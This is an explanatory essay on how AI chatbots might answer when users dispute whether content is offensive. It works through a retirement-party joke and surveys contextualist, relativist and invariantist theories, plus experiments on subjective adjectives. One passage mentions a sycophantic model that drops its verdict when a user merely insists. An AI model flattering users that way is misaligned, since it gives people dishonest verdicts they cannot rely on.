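# How AI systems should answer when users dispute whether content is offensive or harmful

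## What is in dispute when a user says "that isn't offensive"?

People ask AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude whether a joke, a message or an image is offensive, inappropriate or harmful. The model's answer to that question is a *verdict*. When a user rejects the verdict, the model can keep it, drop it or say something different. What it should do depends partly on whether anything makes one person right when two people disagree about what is offensive. Linguists and philosophers have theories about this, and psychologists have tested how ordinary people judge such disagreements. AI researchers have measured how much people differ over offensive content and how models behave when users challenge them. The practical issue is whether a verdict should follow the setting in which someone uses the content, the standard of the person asking, or one standard for everyone.

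### The retirement joke

Suppose a user is writing a speech for a colleague's retirement party and includes a joke about her age, saying that her first office computer ran on coal. He pastes the joke into a chat, explains what the speech is for and asks whether the joke is offensive. The model answers yes, and the user replies, "It isn't."

A user who says "that isn't offensive" could mean several things. He may be adding a fact the model didn't have: "It isn't. She wrote that joke herself and asked me to use it." In that case, he may agree with the model's standard for judging jokes and think only that it had the facts of this one wrong.

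In another version, he states a different standard: "It isn't. Jokes about age are never offensive." He adds no new facts about the colleague or the party, so he is disputing the model's judgment of the same facts.

The user may also simply insist "It isn't," and repeat it if the model doesn't change its answer. This shows that he disagrees but not why. He may know that she wrote the joke and not have thought to mention it, or he may think jokes about age are always acceptable. He may just want approval for a speech he has already finished.

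Suppose the colleague, who did not write the joke, sees a draft of the speech and asks the same model the same question. She thinks a joke that makes her out to be a relic is poor thanks for thirty years of work. Should the model give her the same answer it gave him?

### What "offensive" can mean

Someone who calls the joke offensive may mean that a particular person took offence at it. They may mean that a certain group, such as retired office workers, tends to take offence at jokes like it. Or they may mean that the joke gives people good reason to be offended, whether or not anyone is.

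Observation can check the first two claims. After the party, the user could ask the guests. To learn about retired office workers, he could show the joke to a few hundred of them and count. Guests may be too polite to admit that they minded, and the count will depend on which people he picks, but these are the ordinary difficulties of finding something out. (While the speech is still a draft, of course, nobody at the party has taken offence at anything. On the first reading, the most the model can offer him is a forecast.)

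Whether offense is warranted is a separate question from how people react. Even if the user had all the results, and knew that the colleague laughed, seven guests winced, and four in ten of the retired workers disliked the joke, he could still ask whether the seven had good reason to wince. The numbers are relevant, because a considerate speaker has some reason to drop a joke that hurts many people. But answering the question also requires a view about what counts as a good reason.

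The philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger, in *The Pragmatics of Slurs*, draws much the same line between actual and warranted offence. On her account, a remark may warrant offence but cause none because the only person who hears it shares the speaker's contempt, and a hearer may take unwarranted offence because she has misunderstood. Bolinger also distinguishes the claim that a hearer was *rational* to take offence given what she knew. In the version where the colleague wrote the joke, a guest who does not know that might reasonably take offence on her behalf, even if the joke does not warrant it.

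Sincere offence can also come from people whose complaint deserves no weight. *Duluth at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), which describes a program for spotting offensive tweets, gives the example of a totalitarian leader deeply offended by reports of his regime's human rights abuses. Few people would call the reports offensive in the sense that gives anyone a reason not to publish them, even though the leader's feelings are real and a survey of leaders like him might find them typical.

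In *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, Simester and von Hirsch (2002) argue that an objector must give a reason beyond dislike. In their example, a stranger who says that a garish Day-Glo orange tie gets on his nerves has not shown that the wearer did anything offensive. He would have a reason if it were his birthday party and the wearer knew how he hated the colour, or if the two of them were stuck on a submarine for three months. Their target is the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who asked when the criminal law may prohibit offensive conduct and held that the audience's reasons do not matter. Feinberg counted it in favour of prohibition if nearly everyone would predictably take serious offence, though he weighed this against such things as how easily people could avoid the conduct and how much it mattered to the person doing it. His test relies on the second reading of "offensive", while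 his critics want the third. Their dispute does not apply directly to chatbots, whose verdicts punish nobody, but a user who asks "is this offensive?" may be asking either whether most people would take offence or whether they would have a reason to.

Some institutions have to answer more than one of these questions at once. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* defines harassment as unwanted conduct, related to a characteristic such as age, that has the purpose or effect of violating someone's dignity or creating an offensive environment for them. To decide whether conduct had that effect, a tribunal must consider the person's own perception, the other circumstances, and whether it is reasonable for the conduct to have that effect. In *Greasley-Adams v Royal Mail Group Limited* (2023), a driver complained of disparaging remarks that he had learned about only through an investigation into his own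 conduct. The lower tribunal accepted that the remarks had offended him but rejected his claim, because it did not think it reasonable for remarks that emerged from a proper investigation to have the effect the Act describes. The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld that decision and also rejected the argument that the remarks could have violated his dignity before he knew of them. A complaint about effect therefore has to meet both a test the judgment calls subjective, whether the person perceived the effect, and one it calls objective, whether it was reasonable for the conduct to have it. When a chatbot says only that something is "offensive", the user has to guess which question it answered.

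In *Subjective Isms?*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) argue that AI researchers working on abusive language detection also confuse whether a reader takes offence with whether a statement is sexist or racist. By the same reasoning, a joke that rests on a stereotype about old people would still rest on it even if the colleague laughed.

### Standards, and disagreements without a mistake

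The second version of the user's reply depends on a standard. A *standard* is the set of considerations someone uses to judge whether content is offensive, inappropriate or harmful, together with a threshold for how much it takes before the word applies. The considerations might include who the target of the joke is, who wrote it and who will be in the room. Two people can agree on all of those and still disagree about the threshold. One may think a mild dig at someone's age is enough, while the other thinks it takes real cruelty.

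The philosopher Chang Liu argues in *Toward a Theory of Offense* (2021) that a person feels offended only if she endorses a norm and judges that another person's act violates it. By a norm, Liu means a possible rule, such as "do not use racist language", whether or not any society follows it. Telling someone that she should not be offended can therefore mean either that the act did not violate her norm or that the norm is a bad one. Liu's example of the second is a white supremacist who is offended by racial justice. Racial justice does violate his norm, but his offence is still inappropriate.

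The user's first two replies show this difference. In saying "She wrote it herself," the user denies that the joke breaks the norm against belittling people for their age, but doesn't dispute the norm. In saying "Jokes about age are never offensive," the user rejects the norm itself. A model that treats every "it isn't" as a challenge to its standard will miss the first kind of correction, which may be easier to act on.

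When people disagree because they apply different standards to the same facts, it can seem that neither is mistaken. Philosophers call this *faultless disagreement*. Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* defines it as a case where one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. Two people who disagree about whether sardines are tasty do not assume that either of them is mistaken, as they would if they disagreed about how many others were in the room. Kölbel adds that even disputes about taste can involve plain error. Someone who ranks two film stars by looks, having forgotten what one of them looked like, may need only a photograph to correct the ranking.

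"Fault" is ambiguous too. Wright's *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism and Faultless Disagreement* (2021) distinguishes holding a false opinion from reaching an opinion carelessly, and counts a disagreement as faultless only if neither party does either. In the version where the colleague wrote the joke, the model may have reasoned well from what the user had told it and still reached a false verdict. The disagreement would then not be faultless in Wright's sense, even though the model wasn't careless, and the new fact could end it.

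"Jokes about age are never offensive" is a better candidate for faultless disagreement, because no photograph or missing fact seems likely to settle it. But the user may still be at fault for having a bad standard, as the white supremacist does. When a user merely insists that something isn't offensive, nobody can tell which kind of disagreement he is having until he says more, so it may be sensible to ask him.

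### Four kinds of answer

A model can answer the user and the colleague in at least four ways. A *context-fixed answer* is a verdict by the standard of the setting where the content is used, such as the office party for the retirement joke, and is the same whoever asks. A *user-relative answer* is a verdict by the standard of the person asking. A *single-standard answer* is a verdict by one standard applied to every setting and every user. An *attributed answer* reports who would find the content offensive and by what standard, without giving the model's own verdict.

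The answers given to the two askers below assume that the colleague did not write the joke, that people in the office disapprove of jokes about age, and that the model's single standard, if it has one, also counts against such jokes.

| Kind of answer | To the user, who thinks age jokes never offend | To the colleague, who thinks this one does |
|---|---|---|
| Context-fixed | "Yes, for a speech at this party." | "Yes, for a speech at this party." |
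| User-relative | "No." | "Yes." |
| Single-standard | "Yes." | "Yes." |
| Attributed | "People who dislike jokes about age would find it offensive. People who think age is fair game would not." | The same report |

The context-fixed and single-standard answers agree here only because of the assumptions. If the joke were told at a comedy night where the audience had paid to hear people insulted, the context-fixed answer might become "no" for both askers. The single-standard answer could not change merely because comedy audiences are more permissive, but it could change with the facts. If the one standard is that a joke is offensive when it humiliates its target, then it matters whether the target volunteered. The setting can therefore supply facts that any standard might take into account, but only a context-fixed answer also takes the standard itself from the setting.

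This is also why the user's three replies have different effects. The fact that the colleague wrote the joke could change any of the verdicts. The user's claim that jokes about age are never offensive changes only the user-relative verdict, unless it also reveals something about the party. An attributed answer need not change if it already mentioned people who share his view.

When a user merely insists that something isn't offensive, it can be hard to tell why a model changes its verdict. A model that gives user-relative answers can treat the insistence as weak evidence of the user's standard and change its verdict for that reason. A sycophantic model, one prone to telling users what they want to hear, would back down in the same words. One difference is that a user-relative answer can still go against the user. If he has said that he finds it offensive to mock people for things they cannot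 help, and the joke does that, then the joke is offensive by his own standard, however often he denies it.

The user-relative row raises a worry because the model has told one person "no" and another "yes" about the same joke at the same party. Contextualism and relativism disagree about whether both answers could be true, because contextualism takes the standard for a sentence's truth from the context in which someone utters it, while relativism takes it from whoever assesses it. The attributed answer avoids this worry by reporting who would mind, which can be checked by observation and may be all the user wanted. But it doesn't tell him whether those people would be *right* to mind, if that was his question.

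### A true verdict and a good reply

Knowing which verdict is true does not settle what the model should say. If the joke is offensive by whatever standard counts, "yes" is true but does little to help a man who has a speech to give. A reply that says what is wrong with the joke and suggests another, or one that asks how well he knows her, might help him more. If she wrote the joke and "no" is true, a good reply might still mention that the guests will not know she wrote it, and that he could tell them.

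AI companies treat the second question as a matter of policy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for how its models behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says its model should be exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful and caring about the world. A true verdict could fail to meet that standard if it were curt or useless.

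The two questions are connected, mainly through honesty. A model should not say "no" to please the user when it has good reason to think "no" is false. But honesty still leaves the model a choice of answers. It might know the true verdict and still do better to give an attributed answer, if the user needs to know how other people will react. Similarly, a theory on which the user's "it isn't" is true by his own standard would not show that the model should answer by that standard. He already knew his own view of the joke, and he may have asked because the people at the party have other views.

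## Is a verdict made true by the context or by whoever assesses it?

The user and the model can agree on every fact about the retirement party and still give opposite answers about whether the joke is offensive. Linguists and philosophers of language have several theories about what would make one of those answers true, developed mainly for sentences such as "Roller coasters are fun" and "This chili is tasty". In *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, Lasersohn (2005) calls words like "fun" and "tasty" predicates of personal taste, and leaves open whether more charged words such as "good" and "beautiful" belong in the same group. "Offensive" may differ from "tasty" too, but the theories are easier to understand if we suppose for now that it doesn't.

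### Four truth conditions

A truth condition states what has to hold for a sentence to be true. For "the joke is offensive" it has to mention a standard, and the theories differ over which standard counts:

- Invariantism: "The joke is offensive" is true if and only if the joke is offensive by the one correct standard, whoever utters the sentence and whoever judges it.
- Indexical contextualism: A speaker who utters the sentence says that the joke is offensive *by the standard that the context supplies*. The utterance is true if and only if the joke is offensive by that standard.
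- Nonindexical contextualism: A speaker who utters the sentence says only that the joke is offensive, which is the same claim in every context. The utterance is true if and only if the joke is offensive by the standard that the speaker's context supplies.
- Relativism: A speaker who utters the sentence makes the same claim in every context. The utterance is true, as assessed from a given context, if and only if the joke is offensive by the standard that the context of *assessment* supplies.

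The philosopher John MacFarlane, who has done most to develop relativism, calls the invariantist view of "tasty" objectivism. MacFarlane (2014), in *Assessment Sensitivity*, points out that it is less rigid than it sounds. Objectivists can define "tasty" by what pleases a normal human tongue, and they can let the threshold for the word move between conversations, as it does for "tall". They only have to deny that anyone's idiosyncratic tastes make a difference. In the same spirit, someone might hold that a joke is offensive when it gives a reasonable person good reason to take offence, and then the kind of party would matter a great deal. (If the threshold moves, though, this is no longer strict invariantism about standards, because a standard includes its threshold.)

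MacFarlane objects that objectivism makes people look chauvinistic. We call food tasty when we like it, even when we know others don't. If tastiness were an objective property, each of us would be assuming that our own palate detects it and other people's palates don't. We are more careful about colours, since someone who sees red where everyone else reports green will start to wonder whether the lighting is affecting what they see.

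Contextualists avoid the charge of chauvinism by letting the standard vary. The indexical version treats "offensive" somewhat like "I". In Lasersohn's example, when John and Mary each say "I am a doctor", John makes a claim about himself and Mary makes one about herself. Similarly, on this theory, "the joke is offensive" makes a claim about one standard when said in the office and about another when said at a comedy night.

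Nonindexical contextualists think that the claim stays the same and only its truth varies with the standard of offensiveness. They treat that standard the way some philosophers treat time. Those philosophers think that "Socrates is sitting" expresses the same claim whenever anyone says it, and that the claim is true at noon and false at one o'clock when he gets up. On this view, the time isn't part of what the speaker says, but it determines whether the speaker is right.

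Weatherson and Shirreff (2017), in *Relativism*, note that hardly anyone disputes that truth can depend on the context in which someone utters a sentence. Relativists add that it can also depend on the context in which someone assesses the sentence. Suppose the colleague and the user each read the model's "yes" in a saved chat, and she finds it true by her standard while he finds it false by his. According to relativism, neither has misread it, and there is no further question about which of them has found its real truth value.

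Only the standard varies with the assessor. MacFarlane's truth condition takes the facts from the situation in which the speaker made the claim, so if the colleague wrote the joke herself, that is true for every assessor. The user can also be wrong about what is true for him, because he can misapply his own standard.

Lasersohn's version makes truth relative to a "judge". When John says that roller coasters are fun and Mary says that they aren't, Mary denies exactly what John asserted, yet each claim can be true relative to the person who made it. MacFarlane reads Lasersohn as a fellow relativist because Lasersohn lets the person assessing the sentence help determine who the judge is. If the speaker's situation always determined the judge, the theory would be a form of nonindexical contextualism, not relativism in MacFarlane's sense.

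A relativist about "offensive" can say without contradiction that the theory is true for everyone, because it is a theory about a word and does not call anything offensive. A familiar objection is that relativism refutes itself, since relativists seem to present their own theory as simply true. That may be a problem for someone who thinks all truth is relative.

### The disagreement that contextualists seem to lose

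The main objection to contextualism is that it lets both sides be right only by removing their disagreement. In Lasersohn's example, John says "I'm a doctor" and Mary replies "No, I'm not a doctor!" Her "no" is bizarre because the two claims don't conflict. If "offensive" means offensive by the speaker's standard, then the model's "yes" means that the joke is offensive by the model's standard, and the user's "it isn't" means that the joke is not offensive by his. Those claims don't conflict either, so the user's denial should sound as odd as Mary's, but it doesn't.

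MacFarlane supports the objection with the word "local", which plainly depends on context. If Abe in Anchorage calls a bar local, Sam in Savannah can't sensibly reply, "I disagree, though it may be local to you." But people do say, "I disagree, though it may be tasty to you." We also argue about whether sprouts are tasty, by pointing out that they taste of grass, but we rarely dispute someone's report of what they like.

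Contextualists can answer that the standard belongs to a group. If the model and the user are both talking about the standard of the party, they really disagree, because one asserts what the other denies. Lasersohn illustrates a problem with this answer using a roller coaster ride. Mary says, "This is not fun," and John replies, "Oh, yes it is!" If "fun" meant fun for both of them, John would be claiming to know Mary's feelings better than she does. If it meant fun for most people like them, John could win the argument with a survey, but no survey will convince Mary that the ride is fun.

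*Metaethical Contextualism* (Silk, 2017) states the same dilemma for moral language, which is arguably closer to "offensive" than talk about roller coasters is. In one example, Alice says that Sally must give to charity, and Bert, who knows just as much about Sally's finances, says that she needn't. If Alice is talking about her own moral norms, she is in a good position to make the claim, but Bert has no reason to deny it. If she is talking about norms that the two of them share, Bert can deny the claim, but Alice may not have been justified in making it without first finding out what he thinks.

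How serious this problem is depends on what the user was asking. A man who wants to know whether a joke is suitable for Friday's speech probably would change his answer if a survey showed that nine in ten guests objected to it, so a group standard suits his question better than it suits Mary's ride. The group standard fits less well if his reason is that jokes about age are never offensive. He then rejects the guests' standard along with the model's verdict, and telling him that the guests hold that standard misses his point. MacFarlane would allow that some uses of "tasty" concern a group and others only the speaker. He thinks the trouble is that people call food tasty because they like it themselves, and others disagree with those same uses.

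### What contextualists say in reply

One reply is that people can use "no" to reject something other than the claim a speaker has made. If someone says that Sally won two medals, "No, she won three" makes sense even though anyone with three medals has also won two. The person replying is rejecting the suggestion that she won only two. Similarly, Alice's remark about her norms may suggest that Bert should accept them, and Bert can reject that suggestion without disputing what her norms are. Some contextualists develop this into the idea that such speakers are negotiating how to use a word.

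Silk, who defends a form of contextualism, thinks contextualists have underestimated what they still have to explain. On their view, a moral claim is about what one set of norms requires, yet such claims regularly suggest that the listener ought to adopt those norms. "I'm hungry" does not regularly suggest that the listener ought to be hungry too. Besides showing that people *can* use a sentence to promote a standard, contextualists need to explain why people do it routinely with moral words and hardly ever with "I" or "that".

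Björnsson and Almér, in *The Pragmatics of Insensitive Assessments*, try to explain this by looking at what people do when they say "yes" and "no". In their example a boy called Eduardo, his mouth full of fish sticks, says they are really tasty. His sister Felicia says, "No, they are too bland," and asks for the other kind next time. She ignores what he was trying to get right, which was whether the fish sticks suited *him*. Her "no" still sounds natural because she has an interest in what the family buys. Björnsson and Almér conclude that someone assessing a claim can reasonably ignore the speaker's standard, even though that standard determines whether the claim was true. The user's "it isn't" might work the same way if he mainly cares about what goes into the speech.

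They also notice that some ways of objecting sound worse than others. Felicia's "no" is fine, but many people would balk if she said "That's false" or "He is mistaken." MacFarlane, however, lists "That's false" and "You're mistaken" among the replies people naturally give to claims about taste, and treats them as evidence against contextualism. So the two sides disagree partly about what sounds right, and philosophers' intuitions are not a very reliable way to settle that.

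In *Reply to Lasersohn, MacFarlane, and Richard* (2010), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne say that relativists have been attacking a strawman, and that people see a disagreement only to the extent that they naively take such matters to be objective. As the naivety fades, so does the impression that anyone disagrees. That may well describe some quarrels about food. But MacFarlane argues that contextualists can't rely on this explanation too heavily, because it attributes a systematic mistake to ordinary speakers, and they rejected objectivism for doing the same.

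### Taking a verdict back

The objection in its original form does not apply to nonindexical contextualism, because on that theory the user denies the same proposition that the model's answer expresses. MacFarlane argues against the theory by considering what people do when their own standards change.

As a child, MacFarlane told his mother that fish sticks were tasty. He no longer likes them, and if someone reminded him of the remark, he would take it back. He wouldn't say that they *were* tasty in those days, which would suggest that the fish sticks had changed. Nor would he say that he had only meant they were tasty to him at the time. Contextualists of either sort have trouble explaining this, because the boy's remark was true by the standard of the context in which he spoke, so the man seems to have nothing to take back.

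MacFarlane calls this act retraction. Someone who retracts a claim no longer has to defend it, and other people may no longer rely on their word for it. Retracting a claim does not mean admitting that it was careless or improper to make it. If you say on good evidence that Uncle Jack is coming to lunch, and Aunt Sally then rings to say he has broken his leg, you should take the claim back, but nobody can blame you for having made it.

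Relativism needs a rule about retraction because otherwise it would be hard to tell apart from nonindexical contextualism. When someone makes a claim, the context of utterance and the context of assessment are the same, so both theories allow exactly the same claims at any given time. MacFarlane expresses this shared requirement as a rule that a speaker may assert only what is true as assessed from the speaker's current context. The theories differ later, under MacFarlane's Retraction Rule, by which a speaker must take back an earlier claim if it is not true as assessed from the speaker's context *now*.

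The rule also shows what relative truth is for. MacFarlane borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett, in which a Martian learns to pick out every winning position in chess but might still not understand winning, if it thought players were trying to avoid those positions. Similarly, a list of which sentences are "true as assessed from" which contexts would be useless without an account of what speakers should do in response. MacFarlane says they should take back some of their claims.

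Suppose the model calls the retirement joke offensive in March, by the standard of an office that dislikes jokes about age. A year later the office has come to enjoy them, and the user brings up the old verdict. A contextualist would let the model stand by the verdict, because it was true by the standard of the conversation in which the model gave it. A relativist would have the model take it back if the office's new standard is now the relevant one.

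Nonindexical contextualists are closer to relativists than they can seem. In *Faultless disagreement without contradiction*, the philosophers Justina Berškytė and Graham Stevens (2022) argue that, for a nonindexical contextualist, if Yvonne truly says that roller coasters are fun, Wendy must be mistaken when she judges what Yvonne said to be false. But on MacFarlane's account of the everyday word "true", a nonindexical contextualist can let Wendy say correctly, by her own standard, "What Yvonne said is false." Wendy still can't say that Yvonne's *act* of saying it was incorrect. Similarly, the model could consistently call its claim from a year earlier false and have no duty to retract it, though this can seem odd at first.

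Contextualists can also explain retraction by saying that people who call something tasty are predicting what would please a better-informed version of themselves. Someone whose palate has improved would then have good reason to take back an earlier claim. MacFarlane replies with the case of Sam, who has signed up for a course in apple tasting and expects it to transform his tastes. On the first day the instructor hands him four apples and asks which is tastiest. If the question were about his future preferences, Sam ought to shrug, but he answers at once. "Offensive" may differ from "tasty" in this respect, since someone about to learn a good deal about how older workers are treated might reasonably hold off on saying that jokes about age never offend.

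Kneer (2022) argues in *Contextualism Versus Relativism* that experiments can test both of MacFarlane's rules, because they are claims about how English speakers behave. Even if the Retraction Rule is right, it does not oblige a model to back down whenever a user objects. Under MacFarlane's separate rule for rejecting another person's claim, the user may, but need not, reject the model's "yes" if it is untrue as assessed from the user's context. The duty to retract falls on whoever made the claim and depends on that speaker's own context. The user's saying "it isn't" three times therefore does not oblige the model to retract unless it changes which standard is relevant to the model's assessment.

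### Frege's objection

Relativists say they can preserve the disagreement that contextualists lose. The logician Gottlob Frege doubted this long before these theories existed. He wrote that if something were true only for the person who held it, different people's opinions would not contradict each other. Berškytė and Stevens, themselves relativists, accept much of this objection and have changed their theory to meet it.

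Berškytė and Stevens start from a tidied-up version of Lasersohn's definition of contradiction. Two claims contradict each other if there is no judge for whom both are true or both are false. "The joke is offensive" and "the joke is not offensive" meet this definition. But Berškytė and Stevens argue that this shows only that *one person* could not consistently accept both. It doesn't show that there is a conflict when the colleague accepts one and the user accepts the other, because each claim is true for the person who makes it. They think a relativist who takes the relativity of truth seriously should say that claims contradict each other only relative to a single context of assessment. On that definition, the user and the colleague don't contradict each other.

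MacFarlane holds that two people disagree, in the sense that matters most for taste, if there is no context from which both of their claims are accurate. Berškytė and Stevens reply that this still only shows what the user can't accept from the colleague's perspective, and the user was never trying to judge the joke from that perspective.

Much of this depends on whether anyone can assess the dispute from a neutral position. On MacFarlane's theory, anyone who assesses the two claims, even a bystander, does so from some context, in which at most one of them is true. He thinks it makes no sense to say, "I disagree with you, but what you believe is true." Berškytė and Stevens agree that the people in the dispute can't say that, but think a bystander can say that Yvonne and Wendy disagree and that what they both believe is true. (They report that a reviewer found even this sentence a little odd.)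 MacFarlane could answer that the bystander has switched standards partway through, and really means that each belief is true by its holder's standard. A model that tells the user and the colleague that they are both right would be in the bystander's position. Its answer would be easier to defend if it said whose standard it was applying to each view.

Berškytė and Stevens argue that the missing disagreement is between people's attitudes. Their theory, expressive-relativism, still treats truth as relative but adds that words of taste express a feeling, much as swear words do. Someone who calls a band "shit" describes it and also shows contempt for it. When Yvonne says the ride is fun and Wendy says it isn't, both claims can be true, but the two still disagree because their attitudes clash and neither will adopt the other's perspective. In the case of the joke, the colleague's "it's offensive"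 would express disapproval, and the user's "it isn't" would be a refusal to share that disapproval.

The hybrid avoids a problem with the older theory called expressivism, on which such sentences *only* express attitudes. A user who says "If it's offensive, I'll cut it" isn't expressing disapproval of anything, so "offensive" must contribute something else to the meaning of the sentence. Expressive-relativists can say that it contributes a claim with a relative truth value. But their explanation of disagreement seems incomplete. MacFarlane observes that if Lizzie says she likes Sam, Sal can't reply, "You're wrong, I hate him," although their attitudes clash as sharply as anyone could wish. People do say "You're wrong" about whether a joke is offensive. Expressive-relativists could explain this by saying that "wrong" applies to the claim, which is false by the objector's standard, but then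 the claim is doing some of the work that they wanted attitudes to do. (For a chatbot they would also have to say whose disapproval its "yes" expresses.)

### Are these really two theories?

Isidora Stojanovic has argued that contextualism and relativism are little more than notational variants, meaning one theory written in two ways. Pérez-Navarro sets out the argument in *No matter who* in order to reply to it. A contextualist puts the standard inside the claim, which becomes "the joke is offensive by standard S". A relativist leaves it outside and asks whether "the joke is offensive" is true relative to S. Stojanovic provides a procedure for translating each theory's sentences into the other's, and the truth values match whichever standard is used.

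Lasersohn answered that the translation loses what people say. A contextualist who fills in the standard gets a different claim for each standard, while the relativist has one claim throughout. If the contextualist leaves the standard blank to keep a single claim, that claim is true or false only relative to a way of filling in the blank, which is what relativism holds.

Relativists also say that the context of assessment selects the standard, but Stojanovic argued that whose standard is relevant depends on the conversation, not on a general principle of meaning. Sometimes it will be the speaker's and sometimes the assessor's, and a contextualist can allow for both.

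Pérez-Navarro replies that this flexibility ends once someone has spoken. The conversation may well select the colleague's standard, even if the user is the one typing. But for a contextualist, the sentence and the context of utterance then permanently settle whether the utterance is true. A relativist holds that they never settle it on their own, because people can go on assessing the same utterance from new contexts. A contextualist who no longer held that an utterance's truth is settled this way would have become a relativist.

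This seems right as far as it goes, and it gives a practical test. The two theories will rarely differ on what the model should have said unless someone returns to its answer later, as can happen with saved chats, screenshots and old verdicts.

### The retirement joke under each theory

The table below shows what the theories imply for the model's "yes". It assumes that the conversation supplies the standard of the office party, which counts against jokes about age, and that the one correct standard, if there is one, also counts against them. The user and the colleague each assess the verdict by their own standard. The last column covers the case where the office later comes to accept such jokes and its new standard is the relevant one when the model reconsiders.

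| Theory | For the user, the "yes" is | For the colleague, the "yes" is | Must the model take it back later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariantism | True | True | No. The office has changed its mind, but the correct standard is the same. |
| Indexical contextualism | True | True | No. The claim was about the standard that the party had then. |
| Nonindexical contextualism | True | True | No. The "yes" was true by the standard of the conversation in which the model gave it. |
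| Relativism | False | True | Yes, by MacFarlane's Retraction Rule. |

Expressive-relativists would give the same truth values as other relativists. The invariantist row would change if the model turned out to have been wrong about the correct standard. The model would then have to take back its "yes", because that answer would have been false from the start.

The contextualist rows depend heavily on the assumption about the party. If the conversation had supplied the user's standard instead, the "yes" would be false for him and for the colleague, even though she finds the joke offensive. She would have to read it as a mistaken claim about what counts as offensive by his standard.

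### Why no theory dictates a kind of answer

Contextualists say that the context supplies a standard, but Silk notes that some pick the speaker's, some a community's, and some let it vary from case to case. Björnsson and Almér give examples of speakers who use a standard other than their own. A parent asks whether something is tasty, meaning tasty for a toddler, and a waiter tells customers that the main course is delicious if they like fish, whether or not he likes it himself. A chatbot is often in the waiter's position. If the user has been asking what he would be comfortable saying, the conversation may supply his standard, and a contextualist will endorse a user-relative answer. If he has been asking about Friday's speech, it will more likely supply the party's, and the contextualist will endorse a context-fixed answer. A contextualist could even accept a single-standard answer if everyone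 understood that the chatbot always applied the same published policy.

Relativists need not favour user-relative answers. By MacFarlane's rule for making claims, the model may assert what is true as assessed from *its own* context, so it may tell the user "yes" even if that answer is false as assessed from his. Relativists expect people to make claims that others can correctly reject.

The standard relevant in the model's context needn't be its own, either. Pérez-Navarro imagines two friends, Alice and Beth, choosing a starter to share. Beth eats only to fill her stomach and has no preferences about food, so when Alice says that black pudding is tasty, Beth relies on Alice's taste to judge the claim. The relevant standard in Beth's context of assessment is therefore Alice's. A model with no stake in the party could likewise rely on the user's standard, or on that of the guests who will have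 to listen to the speech, and relativism doesn't determine which.

Invariantism comes closest to settling the matter. If there is one correct standard and the joke is offensive by it, a plain "no" is false however the user feels about jokes. But an invariantist can still prefer an attributed answer to a verdict, particularly if the model is unsure what the correct standard is.

The choice of theory does affect what a model's answers commit it to. Suppose a model gives user-relative answers, telling the user "no" and the colleague "yes", and the two then compare chats. A contextualist can say that both answers were true, each by the standard of its own conversation. A relativist has to say that at least one of the answers is false from either person's standpoint. An invariantist would agree that one is false and add that it is the same one for both people.

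Attributed answers largely avoid these disputes because they name the standard they use. But an attributed answer makes a different claim from the original verdict. Berškytė and Stevens point out that if Yvonne says a ride is fun, Wendy denies it and Yvonne replies, "Well, it's fun for me," Yvonne has added something new. She has also fallen back on a claim that Wendy has no reason to deny. A model that moves from "it's offensive" to "some of the guests would find it offensive" has likewise changed its claim. The user can accept the new claim without changing his view of the joke, and the new answer neither confirms nor withdraws the model's original "yes".

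## Are "offensive", "inappropriate" and "harmful" subjective in the same way?

Food is tasty only if somebody likes its taste, but a solvent can be harmful to people who never notice it. So theories built on "tasty" may not suit all three of "offensive", "inappropriate" and "harmful". Linguists have tests for sorting subjective words, but the main experiment on the question left out these three, so much of what can be said about them is inferred from how similar words behave.

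### Thresholds and weights

Two people who know Carla's height to the centimetre can still disagree about whether she is tall, because nothing settles exactly how tall someone must be to count as tall. In *Two Kinds of Subjectivity*, Kennedy (2012) analyses "tall" as assigning each person a degree of height. "Carla is tall" is true if her degree reaches the standard for the conversation, which people can disagree about. "Carla is taller than David" compares two degrees and needs no standard, so if two people disagree about it, one of them is wrong.

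Disagreement over "tasty" persists even when people compare two foods. Anna can say that the tripe is tastier than the haggis, and Beatrice can say the opposite, without either seeming mistaken. Kennedy concludes that a second kind of subjectivity comes from assessing a thing's qualities rather than from setting a threshold. On his analysis, "tasty", unlike "tall", has a slot in its meaning for the person doing the assessing.

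People can also disagree about a comparison because they weigh considerations differently. In McNally and Stojanovic's *Aesthetic Adjectives*, two speakers disagree about whether Ayumi is healthier than Mihajlo because one cares more about the heart and the other about the immune system. Sassoon's *Tests of scale structure in multidimensional adjectives* describes a common way to model this, in which a thing's overall degree is the sum of its scores on the different dimensions, each multiplied by that dimension's importance.

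Suppose the user has two drafts of the retirement joke, which we score only for illustration. Draft A scores 6 for belittling the colleague and 2 for embarrassing her in public, while draft B scores 3 and 4. With equal weights, A is more offensive, by 8 to 7. For someone who counts public embarrassment double, B is more offensive, by 11 to 10. But a third draft that scores 2 for belittling and 1 for embarrassment is the least offensive under any weights, as long as both considerations count for something.

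### Which comparisons people treat as fact

In *Multidimensionality, Subjectivity and Scales*, Solt (2018) asked 91 native English speakers to judge dialogues in which two speakers disagree over a comparison. For each dialogue, participants decided whether one speaker had to be mistaken or the two merely held different opinions. In one dialogue, the first speaker says Tommy's shirt is dirtier than his little brother Billy's, and the second says Billy's is dirtier. Solt tested 35 adjectives, divided among four lists, and 20 to 25 people judged each list.

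| Adjectives | Examples | How people classified the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| With standard units of measurement | tall, old, expensive | Almost always fact |
| With a limit at both ends of the scale | full, empty | Mostly fact, with no significant difference from the first group |
| For physical properties without common units | sharp, hard, straight, dirty, salty | Some fact, some opinion |
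| For values, tastes, feelings and mental qualities | good, ugly, tasty, sad, intelligent | Almost always opinion |

Within the mixed group, "straight" and "curved" leaned towards fact, while "clean", "dirty" and "salty" leaned towards opinion. Solt explains the mixed results with an example of two shirts, one spotless except for a grass stain and the other slightly dingy all over. Which is dirtier depends on which kind of dirt matters more, and even one person may have no settled answer. But a shirt covered in oil stains is dirtier than one with a few smudges near the hem, however anyone weighs the dirt. Solt hypothesises that participants who pictured very different shirts answered "fact", while those who pictured similar ones answered "opinion". The experiment did not test this.

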